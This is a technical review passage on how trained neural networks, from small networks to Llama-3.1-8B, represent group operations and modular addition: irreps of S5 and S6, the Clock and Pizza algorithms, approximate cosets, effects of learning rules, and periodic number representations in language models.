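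One prediction concerns S₆, which has an outer automorphism, a relabelling of its elements that exchanges the standard irrep with another five-dimensional one. It also exchanges the other two five-dimensional irreps, one of which is the standard irrep times the sign. The table shows in how many of four runs each irrep was key. Chughtai and colleagues label two of the irreps only 5d-a and 5d-b, and either could be the one exchanged with the standard irrep.

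| irrep of S₆ | no attention | transformer |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 3 | 3 |
| standard | 4 | 0 |
| standard times sign | 3 | 0 |
| 5d-a | 2 | 0 |
| 5d-b | 4 | 4 |

None of the eight networks used an irrep with more than five dimensions. All four transformers used 5d-b, and none used its partner, whichever irrep that is. If each run were independently equally likely to use either, all four would use the same one with a probability of one in eight, so this is not evidence against the prediction. The four runs may also have shared their training pairs, and a particular selection of pairs can favour one irrep.

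Stander and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₆, which is enough to test the prediction. In terms of cosets, it is that neurons for the six subgroups that each fix one object are as common as neurons for the other six copies of S₅. They report that over 99.2% of neurons have some coset concentration, but that figure combines all subgroups, so it can't test this. If 100 networks each used exactly one of the two irreps, and each had its own selection of training pairs, a split more uneven than about 60 to 40 would be hard to reconcile with the two being equally likely.

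### Why the standard irrep beats its partner on S₅

The smallest faithful irreps of S₅ are the two four-dimensional ones, so Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to choose between them arbitrarily. The preference for the standard irrep is even more puzzling because the other one, standard times sign, performs better for the same total size of weights. With the standard character, the right answer scores only 2 more than the highest-scoring wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap. Multiplying by the sign makes the scores of those wrong answers negative and raises the right answer's lead over the next-highest score to 3.

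The idealised training that He and colleagues analyse favours neither the standard irrep nor standard-times-sign, but a short calculation shows how ReLU could make a difference. Multiplying each of a neuron's weights by the sign of its group element turns a standard neuron into a standard-times-sign neuron. If the network squares its inputs, this multiplies the useful product l(x)·r(y) by the sign of xy. The output weight for xy is multiplied by the same sign, so the neuron's contribution to the right answer stays the same. With ReLU, if x and y have different signs, the neuron receives l(x) − r(y) or its negative instead of l(x) + r(y), and the output weights cannot undo this.

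Wu and colleagues explain the preference by the size of each irrep's smallest ρ-set. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for its partner, whose smallest ρ-set is twice as large. In the partner irrep, the odd permutations that leave object i in place reverse the i-th vector, so the set must contain the five vectors and their negatives.

| irrep of S₅ | smallest ρ-set | neurons in a complete circuit | how often networks learned it |
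|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 2 | among the most often |
| standard | 5 | 25 | among the most often |
| one five-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 | less often |
| standard times sign | 10 | 100 | less often |
| the other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 | less often |
| six-dimensional | 20 | 400 | never |

(The sign irrep needs only two neurons because its circuit is simpler. For the other five-dimensional irrep, Wu and colleagues report that the smallest set has 12 vectors, but the ten pairs of objects that S₅ permutes give a set of ten.) Wu and colleagues state that this order matches the order in which Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks preferred the irreps. The orders match at both ends of the table, and a complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep would not fit into 128 neurons. The match is weaker in the middle, where the networks learned three irreps about equally often, although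 a complete circuit needs 36 neurons for one and 100 for each of the other two.

Networks also learned combinations of irreps that require more neurons than they had. One of the four listed S₅ networks used the sign irrep, both four-dimensional irreps and a five-dimensional one. Together these require at least 163 neurons, so at least one of the network's circuits must have been incomplete.

A weaker version of the explanation avoids this problem. Suppose every neuron of an irrep settles on a random pair of vectors. The 119 standard neurons in the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed would leave 0.2 of the 25 pairs uncovered on average. With 100 pairs, the same number of neurons would leave about 30 uncovered. Irreps with large ρ-sets could still be learned, but they would tend to produce worse circuits, so training might favour other irreps.

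Either version implies that wider networks should learn the partner irrep more often, but the evidence is mixed. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment with 32 to 256 hidden neurons and found that size had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. They also trained four S₅ transformers with 512 neurons, of which two used the standard irrep and two used its partner. This fits the explanation, but four runs are too few to establish that the preference has disappeared.

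### Why larger irreps win more neurons on S₄

He et al. found what looks like the opposite pattern on S₄, whose nontrivial irreps have dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 3. In a wide network, more neurons learned the larger irreps than the smaller ones, even though the smaller ones allow a higher energy.

The researchers attribute the result to the random starting weights, which on average give larger irreps a larger share of a neuron's squared weights. On S₄, the sign irrep starts with an average share of about 4%, the two-dimensional irrep with 17% and each three-dimensional irrep with 37.5%. Competition between the irreps then amplifies the early lead. On S₅, the same reasoning would put the six-dimensional irrep first and the sign irrep last. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had almost the reverse order, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

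| | Chughtai and colleagues on S₅ | He and colleagues on S₄ |
|---|---|---|
| unit they count | networks in which the irrep is key | neurons that end with the irrep |
| nonlinear step | ReLU | squaring |
| training pairs | 40% of the table | the whole table |
| size of the weights | weight decay shrinks them | fixed for each neuron |
| influence between neurons | grows as the scores grow | almost none, because the scores stay small |

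The choice between counting networks and counting neurons is enough to explain the results for the sign irrep. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed, the sign and standard irreps each count once if we count by network. If we count by neuron, the standard irrep has 119 and the sign irrep has 7, a difference in the same direction as He and colleagues found.

The absence of the six-dimensional irrep needs another explanation. In He and colleagues' setting, a neuron keeps the irrep it has settled on, even if this doesn't help the network. In ordinary training, weight decay can shrink neurons that contribute little. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of this selection in networks with few hidden neurons, which sometimes replaced the sign irrep late in training with a larger irrep that generalised better. Many neurons might likewise learn the six-dimensional irrep early and lose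 it later, or ReLU might prevent them from learning it. One could test this by counting the neurons for each irrep throughout training on S₅, changing one row of the table at a time.

The two explanations are therefore compatible so far. The explanation from He and colleagues covers the irrep that a single neuron converges to when the other neurons hardly affect it, while the one from Wu and colleagues covers the circuits that a network of limited width can complete.

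### A few frequencies or all of them

The same differences in design help explain why some networks use only a few frequencies and others use all of them. He et al. trained a network with 1,024 neurons to add modulo 15, and it used all seven frequencies about equally. Nanda et al. trained a transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, and it used five of the 56 frequencies.

Width alone cannot explain why some networks use so few frequencies. If each of 512 neurons were independently assigned one of 56 frequencies at random, each frequency would get about nine neurons on average, and the chance that any frequency had none would be below 1%. Even 128 neurons would cover about 50 frequencies, but Chughtai and colleagues' networks without attention used only six to nine modulo 113, not counting doubles. The transformer also had more than the 448 neurons required modulo 113 by Morwani and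 colleagues' theorem, in which every frequency appears, although that theorem applies to networks that square their inputs. In the networks that use few frequencies, the neurons' final frequencies therefore cannot be independent of one another.

In He and colleagues' setting, the choices of frequency are nearly independent and nothing later removes a frequency. Ordinary training adds several pressures towards fewer frequencies. Weight decay in its usual form favours a few large neurons over many small ones. In Chughtai and colleagues' networks, the input weights are the product of two matrices, and weight decay acts on both. This in effect penalises the sum of the product's singular values, which favours a low-rank product. Each additional frequency raises the rank by two, so the penalty also favours fewer frequencies.

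A third pressure is that the neurons of one frequency give a clean answer only if their phases are spread around the circle. If 128 neurons were split evenly among 56 frequencies, each frequency would have only two or three, too few for the unwanted terms to cancel well. The network of He and colleagues had about 146 neurons per frequency. A narrow network therefore does better with its neurons concentrated on a few frequencies, especially since a handful is enough to give the right answer a large margin. The experiments differ in all of these respects at once, so they do not show which pressure matters most.

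## Whether architectures and learning rules share one algorithm

Two networks can use waves of the same frequency but combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that small changes in architecture lead networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition. Two papers from 2025 argue that these are versions of a single algorithm. The dispute is partly about whether to compare weights, activations or the overall steps of the computation. Networks with different weights can have activations of the same shape, and even networks whose activations differ in shape can follow the same overall steps.

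### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. In the networks they analysed most closely, the trained embedding vectors placed the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a lies at (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59.

"The Clock and the Pizza" gives the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. This algorithm multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of their sum, which is like turning a clock hand by one angle and then by the other.

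The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two embeddings instead, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, which give the Pizza algorithm its name. A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, so the network has to treat both sides alike. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so the Pizza algorithm does not need to multiply its inputs.

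The Pizza algorithm does poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but pairs that come close get small scores because of the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The same factor appears in Yip and colleagues' numerical integration account, which explains how ReLU neurons carry out the algorithm's last step.

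Zhong and colleagues introduced two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a score changes with the embedding of a and with the embedding of b. Each change is a vector, and the measure is the average cosine of the angle between the two. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the vectors are equal and the cosine is 1. For an exact Clock the cosine is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.
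- Distance irrelevance concerns the scores of the right answers. It is their standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| nonlinear step | multiplication | absolute value |
| score of c | cos(w(a+b−c)) | \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| · cos(w(a+b−c)) |
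| attention in the example network | trained | constant |
| gradient symmetricity of the example | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| distance irrelevance of the example | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The researchers also reduced the example networks to a few of their circles. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right and failed completely when the two inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance of the one-circle scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas are so similar that even exact Pizza scores would share 81% of their variance with the Clock formula, so the 75% does not mean that the network was partly a Clock.

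Attention matters because a trained head can compute products, although in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it did so for only two of the five frequencies. Zhong and colleagues mixed trained attention with constant attention in varying proportions. One-layer transformers learned the Pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the Clock algorithm when it was mostly trained, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of trained attention to learn the Clock algorithm.

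These results cover a minority of the trained networks. By the researchers' strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and networks without attention, each with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly all neurons in every architecture received the same kind of input,

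cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

which is one wave in a plus one wave of the same frequency in b. The researchers call this a simple neuron. Across many training settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with fitted waves without lowering the network's accuracy. After they relabelled the numbers so that each neuron had frequency 1, neurons from all three architectures looked alike. In deeper layers of transformers, some neurons also contained a wave in a+b.

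The researchers describe these neurons with approximate cosets, a looser version of the exact cosets found in networks for S₅. Modulo 6, the wave of frequency 2 is 1 on the coset {0, 3} and −1/2 everywhere else. Modulo 7, where no such cosets exist, the wave of frequency 3 is 1 at 0, 0.62 at 2 and 5, and negative at the other four numbers. The set {5, 0, 2} is an approximate coset because its members are consecutive when counting in steps of 2, and a neuron with this frequency responds to them similarly but not equally.

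McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron is active only on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. This can be a weak constraint, because their definition of an approximate coset admits any run of evenly spaced numbers, including the whole group. Consider a neuron modulo 7 that receives cos(2πa/7) + cos(2πb/7). If a is 0, the first wave is 1 and the second never falls below −0.90, so the neuron is active for every b and therefore for every possible answer. Since its activity alone rules out no answer, the addition network has to combine the activation strengths of many neurons. In the S₅ circuit, by contrast, a positive output means that the product lies outside one coset.

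The proposed common algorithm is an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one solve a problem modulo 91 by solving it modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the answer leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13, it must be 10. Each remainder places the answer in a coset, and the two cosets share only one number. In the approximate version, each frequency favours an approximate coset, and the right answer is the number that all frequencies favour.

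For a prime modulus, the analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem is loose. When the modulus is 91, a remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 candidates exactly tied, and only the remainder modulo 13 can break the tie. When the modulus is 113, every frequency gives the right answer the highest score, and adding more frequencies only increases its margin. Even for composite moduli, the networks did not follow the theorem exactly. Modulo 66, networks of all architectures learned frequencies that share a factor with 66 disproportionately often. The symmetry of the task permits this bias because these frequencies belong to different classes from the rest. But a network often learned only one such frequency and combined it with others that do not correspond to exact cosets.

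### Why the number of frequencies grows slowly

McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random and adds up their waves with equal height. A particular wrong answer can compete only if it scores well on most of them, and the chance of this shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each added frequency. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so the required number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n. By their theorem, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

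m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead above 0.4. Each tenfold increase in n requires about two more frequencies. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with n over several orders of magnitude, for both prime and composite moduli.

The theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough, but it does not explain why networks learn only a few. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings learned all the available frequencies, about n/2. Adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. The network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 had neither, and its neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

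Weight decay pushes matrix products towards low rank, which could explain the effect of embeddings. The same argument does not apply directly to a second hidden layer, because that layer comes after a nonlinear step. McCracken and colleagues do not determine the cause.

### The shape of the activations

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined all neurons of one frequency together. For each of the 3,481 input pairs modulo 59, the inputs to these neurons form one point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The researchers studied the shape these points form.

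If the neurons are simple, their phases determine the shape. When each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, its input is

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Only the two sums in brackets depend on a and b, so all the points lie in a plane and fill a disc. The two sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. When the phases for the two inputs are independent, the neurons together preserve all four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one angle for a and another for b. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens this torus into the disc.

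The Clock would need a circle at this stage, with one point for each sum, and simple neurons cannot produce one. This follows from the assumption that every neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, so the case against the Clock depends on how well that assumption fits trained networks.

The researchers tested it on the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. For the frequencies they plotted, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and the points formed a disc. So even the published Clock has the Pizza's geometry in its first ReLU layer. In networks without attention, adding the two embeddings also gave a disc, but concatenating them gave a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four dimensions.

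The larger comparison used trained networks with one hidden layer, 703 in total according to the main text but 703 of each of the four architectures according to the appendix. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the input pair that activates it most. When the phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b. They then compared architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical. They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures over all triples of two inputs and a candidate output, whereas the original study sampled 100 triples.

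| architectures compared | strongest input pair | gradient symmetricity | distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant and trained attention | 0.034 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| trained attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| trained attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
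| added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

(Numbers in different columns are not comparable. For the top left entry, the paper also gives 0.024.)

In every column of the table, the two attention architectures are closer to each other than any other pair. But even their smallest difference is statistically significant, and the paper calls their gap in gradient symmetricity very strong. The table also fits poorly with the paper's claim that both are nearly the same as networks with added embeddings. Their distances from those networks are large by Zhong and colleagues' measures, and according to the appendix, neither attention architecture simply adds the embeddings.

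The recalculation still weakens the original division. Networks with trained attention covered a wide range on both measures, and neither measure always separated them from networks with constant attention. Networks with side-by-side embeddings had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so both measures would classify them as Clocks, although they lack the attention that Clocks use to multiply. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures detect whether neurons have different phases for the two inputs.

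To follow the shapes through deeper networks, the researchers used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They examined 100 seeds for each network with one, two or three layers. The first layer mostly gave discs in three architectures and a torus in the networks with side-by-side embeddings. Later layers and the final scores approached a circle in all four. The method still classified some scores as discs, but in the cases they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

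Some of the differences that Zhong and colleagues observed between the Clock and the Pizza remain despite the common first-layer shape. Their Clock's scores depended much less on a − b than their Pizza's did, and the Clock remained accurate with fewer circles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that trained attention gives a few neurons a weak wave in a + b and moves others away from equal phases. They therefore describe attention as a weak nonlinear step, which means a network can be a Clock to a greater or lesser degree.

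### What the learning rule changes

All these networks learned by similar methods. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, meaning both the method that assigns each neuron a learning signal and the optimiser that turns those signals into weight changes. For their main task, addition modulo 31, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each on 60% of the pairs. They compared Adam with eight other optimisers and with deep feedback control, which replaces the usual gradient with a signal from a controller that pushes the output towards the target.

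Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of trigonometric computation. The researchers checked which frequencies the inputs used, how well trigonometric functions fitted the output scores, and whether the results agreed across seeds and rules. For the standard network and their main variant, the fitted function alone gave the right answer for every test pair.

The learning rules differed in how many neurons took part. The researchers measured this with an effective number of neurons, (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector. This number is 256 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights.

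| learning rule | effective neurons in the first layer |
|---|---|
| Adam | 154 |
| deep feedback control | 235 |
| Adam with equal learning signals | 254 |

In the last row, the researchers rescaled each neuron's gradient so that all neurons received equally strong signals, but kept the gradient directions, training pairs and starting weights the same. Training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The contrast was much larger in a layer of 2,048 neurons, which had 332 effective neurons under Adam and 2,046 with equal signals.

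The cause is a competition between learning and weight decay. In the standard setting, Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling the sum. If a neuron's gradient is weak, decay makes up most of this sum and shrinks the neuron. This selection happens during the delay before generalisation. Nearly all neurons took part about equally when the network first fitted its training pairs, but the effective number had fallen to around 60% of the layer by the time it generalised. Switching the rule after grokking also reorganised the circuit, while test accuracy stayed above 95%.

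Networks with evenly spread circuits were more robust to the deletion of random neurons. Networks with concentrated circuits later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by drawing on previously unused neurons. Two networks can thus share an algorithm but differ in how well they tolerate damage and how fast they learn new tasks.

Sager and colleagues still treat the Pizza as a separate algorithm and report that none of their networks used it. Their networks have separate input weights for a and b, like the side-by-side embeddings that led to a torus. They kept this architecture fixed, so no network may have used the Pizza because of the architecture rather than something the learning rules share.

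### One algorithm at which level?

Almost any two of these networks have different weights. Different seeds lead to different frequencies, different learning rules lead to different numbers of active neurons, and trained attention adds products that constant attention cannot form. The shape of the activations doesn't depend on the frequency or the number of neurons, and networks with constant and trained attention have nearly the same shape. Networks that add the input embeddings still differ from those that place them side by side, because adding produces a disc, which loses information that the torus from side-by-side embeddings keeps.

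At the most abstract level, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe all four architectures as mapping a torus to a circle. But this map, which takes two angles to their sum, is modular addition. Any network that starts from circles and answers correctly computes it, so agreement at this level reveals little about how the network works. The findings that could have turned out otherwise are that these networks use circles, need only a few frequencies, and have first layers of simple neurons. Zhong and colleagues found many transformers with non-circular embeddings, so the use of circles is not guaranteed.

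The appropriate level depends on what one wants to predict. Predicting which sums become unreliable when a network loses a circle requires knowing whether its activations form a disc or a torus, while the number of neurons it can lose has to be predicted from the weights.

### Numbers in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, without a fixed modulus. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that the embeddings of whole numbers in several models contain strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and that a version of GPT-2 trained further on addition relied on such waves. A wave of period 10 has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit, and a wave of period 2 separates even from odd numbers.

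Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100. They described each number by a straight line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real activations with these fitted descriptions restored much of a model's preference for the right answer. The same shape for the sum a+b appeared at the position where the models give their answer, and the researchers took this as evidence for the Clock. This evidence is not decisive, because small networks that use the Pizza also end with waves in a+b, so finding such waves does not establish whether the model multiplied.

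Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. This is addition modulo 12, and a network built on the irreps of the integers modulo 12 would use the periods 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2. The model instead used the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. It turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February in later layers.

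Feucht and colleagues tested this by transferring activations between prompts. When they inserted the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the activations for a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model answered 14 (and sometimes 114). Even when the model had named the wrong month, the transfer produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model used the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and these neurons fell into clusters, each with a single period. The researchers could also change the answer by moving activations along the circles, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, so the circles are probably not the whole mechanism. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training of the same model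 made its existing circles more exact.

Goodfire's plain account of this work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls it an open question why the model has small circles when the circle of period 100 already distinguishes all numbers below 100. The suggested reason is precision, since 17 lies very close to 16 and 18 on the large circle. The calculation that explained why networks use several frequencies modulo 113 supports this. For sums modulo 100 and waves of equal height, the period 100 alone gives the right answer a lead of 0.002. Adding the periods 2, 5 and 10 raises the lead to 0.19, and all six periods together give 2.5, about the same as the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network.

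### Whether decimal notation fixes the frequencies

The periods 2, 5 and 10 recur far more widely than any frequency in the small networks. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older methods that only assign vectors to words. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

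A strong wave in a model's number embeddings does not prove that the model can use it, so Fu and colleagues warn against inferring modular structure from a spectrum alone. They trained several architectures on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings for remainders modulo 10. It did no better than guessing on those of an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger. The LSTM's embeddings varied so much for other reasons that numbers with different last digits overlapped. When the researchers replaced all numbers in the training text with random draws that had the same overall frequencies, the transformer's waves remained but its classifier score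 fell to chance. The warning applies less to Nanda and colleagues' network, where ablations had shown that the output depends on the waves.

The frequencies a network learns modulo 113 are arbitrary because of a symmetry that text lacks. Llama 3's tokeniser gives each number from 0 to 999 its own input unit, so the encoding contains no digits or order, as in the small networks. But relabelling the numbers in text makes the data less likely than the original. If every number in a library were multiplied by 3 modulo 1,000, weeks would have 21 days and round numbers would no longer appear unusually often. Models trained on ordinary text therefore have a common reason to learn the same periods.

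Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, to separate the effect of number notation from that of training on text. For numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into groups of three, the networks learned the periods 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers tried. Each three-digit group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carried 1. No relabelling of the numbers modulo 1,000 turns a wave of period 2 into one of period 5, so the symmetry of addition modulo 1,000 already allows networks to prefer some periods over others. Carrying breaks the symmetry further. For example, multiplying every number by 3 preserves addition modulo 1,000, but it turns 300 + 300, which carries nothing, into 900 + 900, which carries a 1.

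The periods depend on the base of the notation. Training in base 15 gave embeddings from which a classifier could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the waves had arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers failed. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 10 and 15 being products of smaller coprime numbers, while 16 is not. This explanation is incomplete, because the inputs' parities determine the parity of the sum in base 16 too.

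Removing the symmetry is also not enough to determine which frequencies a network learns. In another experiment, every number was a single token and no sum exceeded 999. This task has no symmetry, because a relabelling that preserved the sums would have to multiply every number by the new label of 1, and any label above 1 would push 999 out of range. The waves still differed between seeds and optimisers, and none of the networks settled on the decimal periods.
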